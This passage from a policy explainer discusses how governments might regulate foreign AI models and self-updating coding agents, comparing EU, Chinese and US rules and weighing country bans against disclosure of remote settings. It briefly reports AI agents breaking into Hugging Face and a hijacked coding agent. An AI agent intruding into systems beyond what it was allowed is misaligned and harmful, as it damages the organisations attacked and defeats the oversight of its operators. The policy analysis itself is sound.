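In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate countries of concern and restrict high-risk suppliers from those countries in critical sectors. The main target is telecoms equipment. The restrictions would apply only to systems that the Commission identifies as key assets, so they would cover a Chinese coding agent at a power company only if the company used it in one of those systems. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the proposal first.

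### What force did China's warning have?

The July alert about Claude Code was advice and carries no penalty of its own. Companies may still feel pressure to follow it, because Chinese law requires network operators to deal with security risks, and a state-owned company that had a breach after ignoring the warning would struggle to justify that decision. Alibaba's ban was a company rule for its own staff.

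China can exclude a supplier through its internet regulator, which can review products that operators of critical infrastructure buy. In 2023 the regulator told those operators to stop buying from the American chipmaker Micron. No such decision against Claude Code is publicly known, and one would have a limited effect because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China.

China's Cybersecurity Law forbids suppliers from putting malicious programs in their products, and requires them to tell users and get consent when a product collects their information. These general rules could apply to a hidden marker in a Chinese agent, but they have no specific provisions on feature flags or changes to a system prompt.

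On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list and required companies to start registering exports of them immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, since a model isn't a physical object. The controls could eventually deprive foreign customers of the next Chinese model, but they don't restrict what an agent may do on a computer in China.

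| Rule | Downloaded weights | Agent tools | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's supply-chain rules | Possibly, with legal doubts | Yes, with a link to a foreign adversary | Named in the rules |
| Defence act, Pentagon section | DeepSeek's | DeepSeek's | Not treated separately |
| Defence act, intelligence section | Unclear | DeepSeek's application | Not treated separately |
| Homeland Security order | Apparently, DeepSeek's | Those that use DeepSeek's model | Not treated separately |
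| Entity List | No | No | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Unclear | Most commercial tools from any country | Automatic security updates by default |
| Chinese alert | No | Some versions of Claude Code, as advice | Recommended as a remedy |

### What should new rules cover?

Most proposals in Washington start with the supplier's country. There is good reason for this, because the country largely determines which government can give the supplier orders, and a purchasing officer can check it quickly. Fedasiuk objects that a ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable, since dozens of sites offer copies, and that it could cover thousands of models adapted by unconnected developers.

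Banning downloaded weights can also remove a useful tool without closing any channel back to the developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the malicious commands in its logs. It ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware instead. Uren says the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, and that no sensitive data had to leave the company.

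Fedasiuk's objection is much weaker for a self-updating tool, because a supplier has to keep sending the updates, and the Commerce Department showed with Kaspersky that it can order a supplier to stop. Someone could copy Kimi Code's public source and maintain it in Ohio, but then Moonshot would no longer control the updates. The bigger problem with a country-based ban on tools is that it wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's marker or the hijacking of Cline.

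Sharma prefers to examine each component separately and to inspect open and closed models alike. Fedasiuk proposes that the Commerce Department use Executive Order 13873 to set security requirements for sites that distribute models, such as records of where a model came from and automatic scans for known signs of tampering. He admits that such reviews will lag behind new attacks and that strict rules may push people towards sites that don't check anything.

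Inspectors would also struggle to keep up with releases. Remler wants Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. When he wrote in June 2026, it had published only three, all weeks or months late. He was writing about models, which come out every few months, but Moonshot released Kimi Code eleven times in September, about once every 65 hours. Even an agency that met his deadline would often finish after the next version was out. Inspectors would do better to examine how a supplier builds, signs and delivers its updates, and to check a sample of releases without warning.

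A disclosure rule could deal more directly with changes after installation. It could require suppliers of agent tools to list the settings they can change remotely, explain which users get different settings, and announce changes to permissions, data collection or the agent's standing instructions before they take effect. Under such a rule, Moonshot would have had to say who its "eligible users" were, and Anthropic would have had to announce the 60-second timeout. The plans discussed so far wouldn't cover these changes. The administration's idea would reveal which model a company uses, and Fedasiuk suggests that the Federal Trade Commission require AI services to disclose where they process and store data.

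One objection is that a supplier acting in bad faith, or under a secret order, would leave the important change off its list. Suppliers also have honest reasons for some secrecy. For example, resellers could have removed Anthropic's marker if they had known where to look. An exception for preventing abuse would be reasonable, but Anthropic would have used it to keep the marker secret. And long lists of changes help only customers who read them. Fedasiuk says his own proposal would "catch the negligent, not the indifferent".

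A disclosure rule would still be useful, because a researcher who found an unlisted setting could show that the supplier had broken the rule without proving what the setting was for. Large customers can put the same duty in their contracts without waiting for a law, along with a right to refuse any remote change the supplier hasn't listed.
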